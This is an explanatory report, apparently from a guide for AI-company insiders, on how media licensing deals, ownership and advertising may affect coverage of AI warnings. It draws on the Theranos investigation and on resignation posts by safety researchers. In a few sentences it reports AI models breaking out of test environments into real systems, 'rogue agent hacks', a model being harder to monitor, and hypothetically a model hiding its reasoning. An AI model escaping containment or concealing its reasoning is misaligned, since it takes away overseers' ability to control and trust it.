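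AI companies probably have many more content deals than the public knows about. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals for content of all kinds, including 24 by OpenAI. It also reported a guess by JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate such contracts for Meta, that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

Payments from AI companies are small relative to a big publisher's revenue, but not relative to its profit. News Corp's two deals could bring in about $100 million a year, though *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that OpenAI pays partly in credits. Ehsan reports that News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million in its latest quarter. The deals would bring in about $25 million a quarter, equal to 1% of that revenue and, before any costs or taxes, 12% of that net income.

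Licensing deals usually run for years, so an AI company can't punish a publisher for one story as easily as an advertiser, who can pull a campaign within days. It would have more influence at renewal, which comes in January 2028 for Axios and in 2029 for News Corp's OpenAI deal. Some newer deals pay by use, such as the one Amazon signed with the British publisher Reach in March 2026. Under such a deal, a company could quietly use a critical outlet's articles less, and the outlet would have trouble proving it. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes publishers as negotiating without knowing how, or how often, AI companies use their work. There is no public sign that any company has punished a publisher this way.

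### Owners

Jeff Bezos, who has owned The Washington Post since 2013, also founded Amazon, chairs its board and is one of its largest shareholders. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which committed in April 2026 to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to the Associated Press' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS over next 10* (2026). So the Post's owner gains when Anthropic does well. The Post's most important stories from AI insiders, on the hurried tests of GPT-4o and the complaint to the SEC, were about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and the paper published them nine months before its own deal with OpenAI, so they are not evidence of how it would treat a warning from inside Anthropic.

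Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing a presidential candidate in October 2024, and the following February he told its opinion section to write in support of personal liberties and free markets. There is no public evidence that he has interfered with the paper's news reporting on AI.

An owner's interests can cast doubt on a decision even if the owner gave no order. CBS held back its interview with the tobacco insider Jeffrey Wigand over the risk of a lawsuit. At the time, the family company of CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, owned the cigarette maker Lorillard, and CBS was being sold in a deal that a huge lawsuit could have disrupted. The legal fear was real, so outsiders could not tell how much these other interests influenced the decision.

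On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* (2026) put the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), the show would keep its editorial independence, and Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that TBPN would answer to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job is to advance the company's interests. The sale gave OpenAI a popular show on which to answer its critics, but insiders lost little, since TBPN had built its audience on friendly access to executives and was never a likely place to take a warning.

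### Newsrooms with reasons to be hostile

Some publishers have a financial interest in bad news about an AI company because they have sued it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after nine months of talks about a deal failed. The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and eight newspapers belonging to Alden Global Capital brought their own suits in 2024. By October 2026, more than 30 local newspaper companies with 400 titles between them had also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and USA Today's owner had sued OpenAI.

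These lawsuits give the publishers' lawyers access to internal documents. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Courts usually forbid lawyers to share confidential evidence with anyone who isn't working on the case, so the lawsuit doesn't give Times reporters private access to this material. Once a document appears in a public filing, any reporter can use it, including those at outlets that OpenAI pays.

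A reader who distrusts a Times story about OpenAI can point to the newspaper's lawsuit against the company, but the Times also takes money from Amazon, a large investor in OpenAI's rival. The Times's latest quarterly results included $4 million in AI litigation costs, according to Ehsan. At that pace it would spend about $16 million a year, which Amazon's payments would cover. Mixed interests like these are common. According to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), News Corp has a deal with OpenAI and is suing the AI search company Perplexity, while The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico have deals with OpenAI and are suing the AI company Cohere.

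OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms have not reliably earned it their goodwill. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million in grants and credits into a programme for local news. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) lists The Seattle Times and Newsday among the first five recipients, each due $500,000 to hire an AI specialist. Two years later both papers had sued OpenAI. The company has continued to fund local news, pledging another $5 million and $3 million in credits to the American Journalism Project in July 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026)).

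Charities concerned about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms, which have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and The Information. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to Anthropic. In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

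OpenAI had a point, since readers should have known from the start that a group in the story helped to pay its author, but the facts of the story still stood. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Tani that the centre never directs coverage, and people at three host organisations said the fellows answer to the hosts' own editors. But a funder can influence coverage by paying for more reporters on its subject. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a viewpoint. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted one. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the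 organisations involved.

### Advertisers and owners in other industries

Economists have studied advertising because they can measure it. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) tested whether mutual fund companies' advertising in a publication predicted favourable mentions of their funds there, using five American publications from 1997 to 2002. Companies that advertise heavily may also run better funds, so the study controlled for past returns, fees, size, independent ratings and the companies' total advertising.

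Advertising affected coverage at three personal finance magazines. An extra $1 million of advertising in Money raised the chance that the magazine would recommend any one of the advertiser's funds from about 0.5% to 0.7%. The chance rose from 0.2% to 0.4% at SmartMoney and from 0.08% to about 0.18% at Kiplinger's. Readers seem to have lost little, because the funds the magazines would otherwise have recommended did about as well.

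The researchers found no such effect at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. One likely reason is that fund companies supplied only 1.1% of the Times's advertising revenue and 3.8% of the Journal's, compared with 15% to 28% at the magazines. Licensing money from AI companies is about 1% of total revenue at the Times and News Corp, so they look more like the newspapers in the study than the magazines. But the Journal column the researchers tracked rarely recommended funds, so it had fewer chances to favour advertisers.

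Deciding whether to cover a car recall is closer to deciding whether to print a warning than choosing among hundreds of similar funds is. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined how American newspapers covered recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. Carmakers want less coverage of their recalls and readers want more, so this gap is hard to explain as newspapers serving their readers. The bias was weaker where newspapers competed with each other for readers, and stronger where they were losing advertising to the internet. The paper also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

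The political scientists Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman studied the influence of owners rather than advertisers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let companies own more television stations, which benefited some newspapers' parent companies and not others. In an article published in 2000, they compared how the papers had reported the proposed change and found substantial differences, with papers whose parent companies stood to gain telling readers less about the possible harms. The study could not show whether owners gave instructions or editors anticipated what owners wanted.

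A fourth study, by Gregory Miller, comes closest to investigative reporting. It looked at companies that the SEC had found guilty of accounting fraud. Unlike the other studies, it found no effect from advertising: according to Reuter and Zitzewitz, journalists were no less likely to break the story when the company's industry advertised heavily. Miller had advertising figures only for whole industries, so he could have missed an outlet that protected its own advertisers.

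### Coverage of AI companies so far

There is little direct evidence on whether financial ties to AI companies affect newsrooms' coverage of AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the AI risks covered by news outlets in six countries and found that American outlets' coverage differed by political leaning. It did not examine the outlets' sources of funding. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that journalists report more commercial pressure in countries where fewer owners control the news, but this is a comparison of 77 countries and does not cover money from AI companies.

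A proper test would compare changes in coverage at outlets that signed deals with changes at outlets that didn't. Suppose a newspaper ran 20 critical stories about OpenAI in the year before its deal and 30 in the year after, while similar papers without deals went from 20 to 50 because OpenAI had become more important. Although the newspaper ran more critical stories after the deal, the deal may have prevented another 20. It may also have prevented none, if the publishers that signed were already less interested in the subject. Secret deals would complicate the comparison further, since some outlets counted as having no deal would be taking money too.

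The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, most of which are encouraging. Vox published its stories on OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 and 22 May 2024, and its parent company announced its OpenAI deal on 29 May. The two companies were presumably already negotiating when the stories ran, so the prospect of a deal did not stop publication. Journalists at Vox and The Atlantic then criticised their own employers in print. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes The Atlantic's Damon Beres calling his company's agreement a "devil's bargain".

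Stories that ran after a deal are better evidence. A year after signing with OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. News Corp announced its OpenAI deal on the day of Vox's second story. In 2025 its Wall Street Journal published Hagey's account of Altman's dismissal, and in 2026 it published details of the three researchers' firing. The New Yorker ran its long investigation of Altman 20 months after its owner, Condé Nast, signed with OpenAI. Axios published the fears of OpenAI and Anthropic insiders while OpenAI was still paying it under a three-year deal. The Journal had also gone against its owner's interests before, when it exposed Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Rupert Murdoch had invested.

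All of these were big stories at large, competing outlets. An editor who buried one would probably have seen it in a rival publication within weeks, and sources would have stopped calling. The recall study suggests that such competition limits bias. The risk is greater for a smaller story that only one newsroom has, such as an undocumented complaint from one engineer. An editor can fairly decide that such a tip isn't worth a month of a reporter's time, and nobody, perhaps including the editor, would know whether the licensing money had influenced the decision. Small outlets that rely more heavily on AI money deserve more suspicion than The Wall Street Journal.

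### What safeguards can't show

Many outlets print a line disclosing their financial ties to AI companies. Axios, for example, ends its story on the Times's deal by noting its own licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. These disclosures let readers take the connection into account, but they seldom include the amount or the renewal date. They also appear only on published stories, so readers learn nothing about stories that editors killed.

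Newsrooms also separate editorial staff from the people who sell advertising and negotiate contracts. This makes it harder for an executive to order a story dropped, but reporters and editors still read the announcement when their company signs a deal. Editors' assurances are weak evidence that the separation works. In 1996, editors at several personal finance magazines said that advertisers had no influence on what they published. Reuter and Zitzewitz later studied three of those magazines and thought the bias they found might have been subconscious, so the editors could have been sincere.

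A publisher could better protect itself with a contract that bars the AI company from ending the deal or cutting payments because of coverage. Since publishers rarely release their contracts, outsiders can't tell how many include such a term. Some terms may add to the conflict of interest. For example, Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, which is fair to the people who wrote the articles but gives them a personal stake in renewing the deals.

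An insider can ask a reporter which AI companies pay the outlet, who owns it and who pays the reporter's salary. If the newsroom holds the story without a good reason, she can take it to a competing outlet, though each additional person who knows about it makes it easier for her employer to identify her.

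## What does the Theranos investigation show about exposing a powerful founder?

The Wall Street Journal exposed the blood-testing start-up Theranos in October 2015, even though Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the newspaper, was an investor. He lost about $125 million. Investors had valued Theranos at $9 billion, but Elizabeth Holmes, who founded it in 2003, held more than 99% of the votes, so neither they nor her directors could remove her. Within a year of the first story, Theranos had closed its laboratories, and Holmes later went to prison. Federal inspectors also contributed to this outcome. A former employee's letter had brought them in before the story appeared, and they could take away the company's licence to test patients' blood. American regulators have no comparable power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

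### The tip and the insiders

Holmes said Theranos could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Much of the press had believed her, and Fortune put her on its cover in June 2014. Late that year, a New Yorker profile made John Carreyrou, a Journal reporter, curious. He was given pause by a passage that called her explanation of the technology "comically vague", according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *How they did it*. A few weeks later Adam Clapper, a pathologist who wrote an industry blog, called him with similar doubts. Clapper put him in touch with Richard Fuisz, an entrepreneur who had known Holmes as a child, and that contact led him to the company's outgoing laboratory director, according to Chief Executive's *Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes And Cult Of Personality CEOs*.

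Clapper and Fuisz had suspicions, but Adam Rosendorff, the lab director, had been responsible for the accuracy of the tests. Carreyrou called him Alan Beam in *Bad Blood*, his 2018 book about the case. Carreyrou told the ONA Student Newsroom (2018) that Beam was one of his most important sources. He also said that he had people explain the science to him 20 times.

Two junior employees added their own accounts. Tyler Shultz was the grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. She passed the email to the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who belittled Tyler's understanding of mathematics, according to KFF Health News' *The man who first blew the whistle on Theranos*.

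Erika Cheung, whom Theranos had hired straight from university, ran those quality checks. She tested samples with known values on the company's machine, the Edison, to see whether the results fell within the acceptable range. She later testified that about one check in four failed. Balwani argued on appeal that only an expert could draw conclusions from this. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) rejected that argument and repeated the trial judge's comparison: anyone who saw several toasters of one model keep burning bread could infer that something was wrong with the model.

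### What Carreyrou could check

The best evidence came from a comparison Theranos had made itself. Regulators require laboratories to test samples sent by an outside body and report the results, which should be close to those of similar laboratories. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) reported that in early 2014 Theranos staff split some of these samples between Edisons and machines from established manufacturers. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Staff asked Balwani which set to report, and he replied that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he told them to report only the results from the other machines, although Theranos was using Edisons for the same tests on patients.

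Carreyrou had read the internal emails, so he didn't need to take the Edison apart or judge for himself whether it worked. Theranos's general counsel, Heather King, responded that preservatives in the samples could interfere with the company's unusual technology and that regulators knew about its procedures. She refused to say how Theranos prepared blood for testing, calling its methods trade secrets.

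A former senior employee told Carreyrou that in December 2014 Theranos ran 15 types of test on its own device, the Edison. It ran about 60 more on ordinary machines with diluted finger-prick blood, and about 130 on ordinary machines with blood from the arm. The Edison therefore handled about 7% of the types of test. Theranos disputed the figure of 15, but Holmes admitted at her trial that it was only a dozen, so Carreyrou's article had slightly overstated what the Edison could do.

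Carreyrou also looked for patients. One woman in Arizona went to Theranos with ringing in her ear and got abnormal results for glucose, calcium and liver enzymes. Her doctor feared a stroke and sent her to a hospital, whose tests two days later found nothing wrong. King called such cases "a handful of patient anecdotes", which was a fair objection because results vary between laboratories and from day to day. In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou describes having his own blood tested at Theranos and at a competitor, which got different results for several values. This was also only one case, but anyone could make the same comparison with more people. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York did so, and Fortune (2016) reported that Theranos had returned 1.6 times as many abnormal results as the two largest laboratory companies.

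### Boies, the sources and Murdoch

Theranos's outside lawyer was David Boies, one of the best-known trial lawyers in the United States. After the widow of a Theranos scientist spoke to the Journal, a lawyer for the company threatened to sue her if she went on making "false statements" about Holmes. Theranos also visited patients and doctors who had talked to the newspaper and asked them to sign prepared statements that the Journal had mischaracterised their comments. Two signed and one refused.

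The company put more pressure on its former employees. Boies's lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to name the Journal's sources. He refused to sign what they gave him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. Boies's firm had a threatening letter hand-delivered to Cheung at an address that hardly anyone knew, and she concluded that Theranos was having her followed. Holmes later admitted on the witness stand that she and Balwani had tried to identify the sources. She called the company's handling of the Journal "a disaster", according to O'Brien's *Elizabeth Holmes testifies she reached out to Rupert Murdoch*.

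Boies's firm also wrote to the Journal and met people there, but did not stop the story. A month before publication, Holmes emailed Murdoch, who owned the newspaper and was one of Theranos's largest investors. A prosecutor later asked her if she had gone to the newspaper's owner to get him to quash the story, and she replied, "I did." She said she had wanted to keep the company's trade secrets out of print. Murdoch did not testify, but by Carreyrou's account in *Bad Blood*, he told her he trusted the editors to handle the matter fairly. The story ran on 15 October 2015.

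Murdoch's restraint cost him his whole investment on paper. *Media Mogul Rupert Murdoch Dumps $125 Million Theranos Stake for $1* (Keown, 2017) reports that he sold his shares back to Theranos for $1 in March 2017, which let him write off the loss against tax. But $125 million was a small part of his fortune, and an order to kill the story might have leaked and damaged the newspaper. An owner with more to lose could decide to intervene. Carreyrou's sources had no assurance that Murdoch wouldn't, and they had far less money than he did to face Theranos's lawyers.

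### After October 2015

Theranos called the story "factually and scientifically erroneous" in a statement quoted in *Theranos Refutes Scathing Wall Street Journal About its Blood Testing Technology* (Keown, 2015). It never sued the Journal. When it made that statement, it was already in trouble with two federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had inspected it that August and September, and Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees clinical laboratories.

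| Date | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2015 | Cheung writes to CMS, and inspectors arrive three days later | Her letter |
| 16 October 2015 | The Journal reports that Theranos has stopped finger-prick collection for all but one test | FDA pressure, before the first story |
| 25 January 2016 | CMS tells Theranos that its laboratory puts patients in "immediate jeopardy" | The CMS inspection |
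| May and June 2016 | Theranos cancels two years of Edison results, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens drops it | The inspection and the publicity |
| July 2016 | CMS orders the loss of its licence and bars Holmes from running a laboratory for two years | The inspection |
| October 2016 | Theranos closes its laboratories | The sanctions |
| 14 March 2018 | The SEC charges Holmes and Balwani with fraud, and she settles | An investigation begun after the story |
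| June 2018 | A grand jury indicts them both | Same |
| September 2018 | Theranos announces that it will dissolve | Lost business, legal costs and a lack of money |
| January 2022 | A jury convicts Holmes of defrauding investors | The indictment |

Cheung's letter prompted the CMS inspection. The story cannot have done so, because the inspection began three weeks before publication. An earlier complaint had been much less effective. In 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name, and an official there replied that what he described sounded like cheating. The state forwarded a formal complaint to CMS, but no public action followed for more than a year. Inspectors had visited Theranos before without being shown the room where it kept the Edisons, according to *Bad Blood*, but Cheung could tell them what to look for.

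Even so, the Journal's reporting may have contributed to Cheung's letter to CMS. She had spoken to Carreyrou and received the lawyers' threat before she wrote it, and she might have kept quiet if either had not happened. After publication the Journal also made public what CMS was finding. Dark Daily (2016), a newsletter for laboratories, credits it with obtaining the agency's letter of 18 March 2016, which warned Theranos that it could lose its licence. Patients and business partners might otherwise have waited months to learn of the warning.

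The Journal's story played a larger part in the fraud case. CMS checks whether laboratories are accurate, not whether founders tell investors the truth. The appeals court wrote that the indictment followed a two-and-a-half-year investigation, which would have begun around the end of 2015, shortly after the story appeared. At trial, prosecutors called Rosendorff and Cheung as witnesses and used the CMS report to help show what Holmes had known about her laboratory.

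The verdict against Holmes came more than six years after the first story. In a 2018 settlement with the SEC, she gave up voting control of the company, paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. The jury later acquitted her of defrauding patients, couldn't agree on three charges about early investors, and convicted her on four others. The judge sentenced her to 135 months in prison. Balwani, whom a second jury convicted on every count, got 155 months. The two also owe $452 million in restitution, including $125 million to Murdoch, according to The Desk (2023).

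The appeals court upheld both convictions. In March 2026 the judge took a year off Holmes's term under a change to the sentencing rules for first-time offenders (Bloomberg Law, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term*, 2026). In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked President Trump for early release, and the Justice Department still listed her request as pending in September (Adams, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*, 2026).

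### How AI companies differ

Theranos sold blood tests that outsiders could check against a standard. A second laboratory could measure the same patient's potassium within days, and regulators already had a definition of an accurate result. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe enough, even for released models that outsiders can test. An insider who says a model is too dangerous to release has to ask a reporter to trust her judgement in a way that Cheung never had to.

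CMS could also act on a finding without proving that anyone had lied. The laboratory needed a federal licence, and the agency could revoke it because the quality controls were failing. An American AI company doesn't need a comparable licence to train a model, and if a reporter showed that its safety tests were worthless, there would be no equivalent inspector to act on the story. The European Union comes closer, since its AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

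Patients with wrong results made the harm at Theranos easy to understand. One witness testified that a Theranos test had wrongly shown her to be HIV-positive. AI also has identifiable victims, including the children at risk in the xAI and Meta stories, and officials responded quickly to the Meta story. But the gravest warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic insiders concern harm that hasn't happened, so reporters have no victims to interview. Even with patients testifying, Holmes's jury acquitted her on every patient-related charge it considered.

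A jury convicted Holmes for what she had told investors. She had put the logos of drug companies such as Pfizer on reports praising the Edison and sent them to Walgreens as the drug companies' own validation. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had claimed $200 million in revenue from the Defense Department. Another testified to seeing a projected profit of $230 million for 2015, a year in which Theranos reported less than $2 million of income to the tax authorities. AI companies have raised far more money than Theranos did, so false statements to their investors could lead to equally serious charges. But a company that cuts its safety tests to launch sooner may make its investors richer, at least for a while, and they would have little reason to complain.

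Holmes also insisted that her product worked, whereas OpenAI has itself warned that AI could cause human extinction. An insider who gives the same warning agrees with the company about the danger but disagrees about how to handle it. That disagreement may be more important than the one over whether Holmes's product worked, but a prosecutor can't bring charges over it.

### Which AI warnings resemble Theranos

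The closest match to Theranos is the case of OpenAI's exit agreements, where documents cast doubt on Altman's apology. The allegation that he misreported the joint safety board's approvals to the directors is similar, because records could show whether the safety board had given them. The promise of 20% of compute is a weaker match because it was loosely worded.

The warning about Q* and the fears that Axios reported in 2026 differ from the Theranos case because they are mainly predictions. Carreyrou's story would have been much weaker if his sources had said only that the Edison might one day harm somebody. Better documents wouldn't have solved this problem, because a leaked memo showing that a researcher predicted disaster in 2026 doesn't prove that she was right.

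An insider can sometimes turn a warning about risk into one about a false statement by comparing what her company knows with what it has told the public. If an internal test shows that a model often hides its reasoning, but the company has published a report saying it found no such behaviour, the reporter has a possible false statement to investigate. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for an AI company, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

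The approach fails if the company admits the problem, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. That left The Information's story with only the fear about how far developers might take the technique, which no internal company record could have confirmed.

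## Should an insider post a warning online instead of going to a reporter?

An insider whose warning is mostly a forecast has no document for a reporter to check, and she can publish an opinion without a newspaper. Several people leaving AI companies have posted their warnings online. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, drew more than 100 million views overnight with seven posts on X. Posting suited him because he was willing to be named and was mainly stating a judgement. An insider who has a damaging document, or who wants to keep her job, will usually do better with a reporter.

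### Resigning in public

Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a thread in May 2024, and other former employees later posted their concerns online. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's AGI Readiness team, gave his reasons for leaving in a newsletter post that October. He wrote that neither OpenAI, any of its competitors, nor the world was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced on X in January 2025 that he had left two months earlier. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called a race to AGI a very risky gamble.

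Brundage and Adler had this freedom partly because of earlier reporting. By the time they left, Vox's stories had pushed OpenAI to drop the exit terms that could have cost them their vested equity.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted a letter on X warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises. Gizmodo complained that he didn't say what the crises were, and that his footnote led readers to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism". A reporter would have asked him what he had seen at Anthropic.

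Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and two days later she explained why in a guest essay in The New York Times. She feared that a company dependent on advertising would come under growing pressure to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not object to advertising in principle. Readers can assess her warning more easily than Sharma's because she identified a decision, explained the risk and proposed alternatives. A guest essay falls between posting online and going to a reporter, since the author gives her own opinions under her own name but a newspaper's editors handle the essay first.

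People who post their own warnings control the wording, but not how the press will summarise it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that week's resignations at the two companies as one story about safety researchers walking out, although Sharma and Hitzig had objected to quite different things.

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a thread of about 340 words, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while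 people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

He was more hopeful about cooperation. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Preventing a global race might still require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions.

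Coxon did not accuse either company of breaking a law, hiding a test result or releasing a particular unsafe model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon told a reporter the day after the thread that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

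That answer seems to contradict his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. The two are consistent if he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible, but many people who saw only the thread may have assumed he had witnessed misconduct.

His allegation that executives say one thing to the press and another in private was the easiest to check, since messages or meeting notes could confirm it. It may not apply to all of them, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a public event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

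Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have begun to vest. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still had equity in OpenAI. He gave up equity he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he already had. Leaving before his equity vested is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but he could still have been wrong.

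### Replies from inside Anthropic

Some of Coxon's former colleagues then confirmed parts of the thread under their own names, which reporters can rarely persuade current employees to do. Fortune (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, backed Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate".

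These replies support less of the thread than they seem to. Hubinger was referring to the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon was writing about the end of this one. All three men worked at Anthropic, so they were not well placed to confirm what Coxon said about attitudes at OpenAI. They also work on safety, and may be more worried than their colleagues.

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Amodei later replied himself. paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." It concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, only about whether to go on building. This kind of answer gives a reporter little to investigate. Piper could check OpenAI's denials against its contracts, but Amodei had not denied anything.

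### Did the thread cause the calls for a slowdown?

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who would work inside each company to check its safety practices. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), he also wanted democracies to coordinate safety standards, and thought that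 a proper slowdown would probably need authoritarian countries too.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Musk replied, "Dario is right." NPR reported that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

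The thread and the essay came only four days apart, but both companies had been moving in this direction for months. In June, Semafor reported that Altman wanted an international body that could slow development when needed, and that Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause. That summer the two companies disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

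The companies had also begun to act. By 19 August OpenAI had announced a pause, which its former director Helen Toner called a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar step at Anthropic on 2 September. Two days before Coxon posted, *Pacing consensus* (2026), by the novelist Robin Sloan, already described a consensus in the industry and quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

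Amodei's explanation fits this history. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" for two reasons. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) summarises them as the Hugging Face attack and AI systems getting better at building their successors. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject "in recent weeks". Hours before the essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that he had told staff he was open to slowing down.

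So the thread probably did not change what either chief executive thought. It may well have affected when they spoke and how many people listened, since Amodei answered Coxon directly. But a company that had just disclosed a break-out, and whose staff were signing letters, had reason to publish such an essay anyway. The thread had a clearer effect on politicians, some of whom responded to it by name, though Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards.

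### How the two routes compare

| | Posting it herself | Going to a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Days to months |
| Wording | She chooses every word | The reporter and editors choose, apart from agreed quotations |
| Checking | Colleagues and critics respond after publication | The newsroom checks first and asks the company for comment |
| Documents | She discloses them herself | The newsroom can describe them without printing them |
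| Anonymity | Possible, but strangers have little reason to believe her | The reporter can confirm her job and withhold her name |
| Legal exposure | She answers for the post | The outlet answers for the story, but she can still be in trouble for the leak |
| Reach | Unpredictable | The outlet's readers, and more if others follow up the story |

Insiders who post warnings online mostly give opinions under their own names, while reporters publish documents from unnamed insiders. The law explains much of this difference. In the United States, a statement of opinion generally can't be libel unless it implies false facts, so a company would struggle to sue over a phrase like "gambling with our lives". But an insider who posts a contract or test report under her own name has publicly broken her promise of secrecy, and the company doesn't need a leak investigation to find her. A newspaper that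 lawfully receives the same document can rely on *Bartnicki* when it publishes, but she can't, because she broke the promise.

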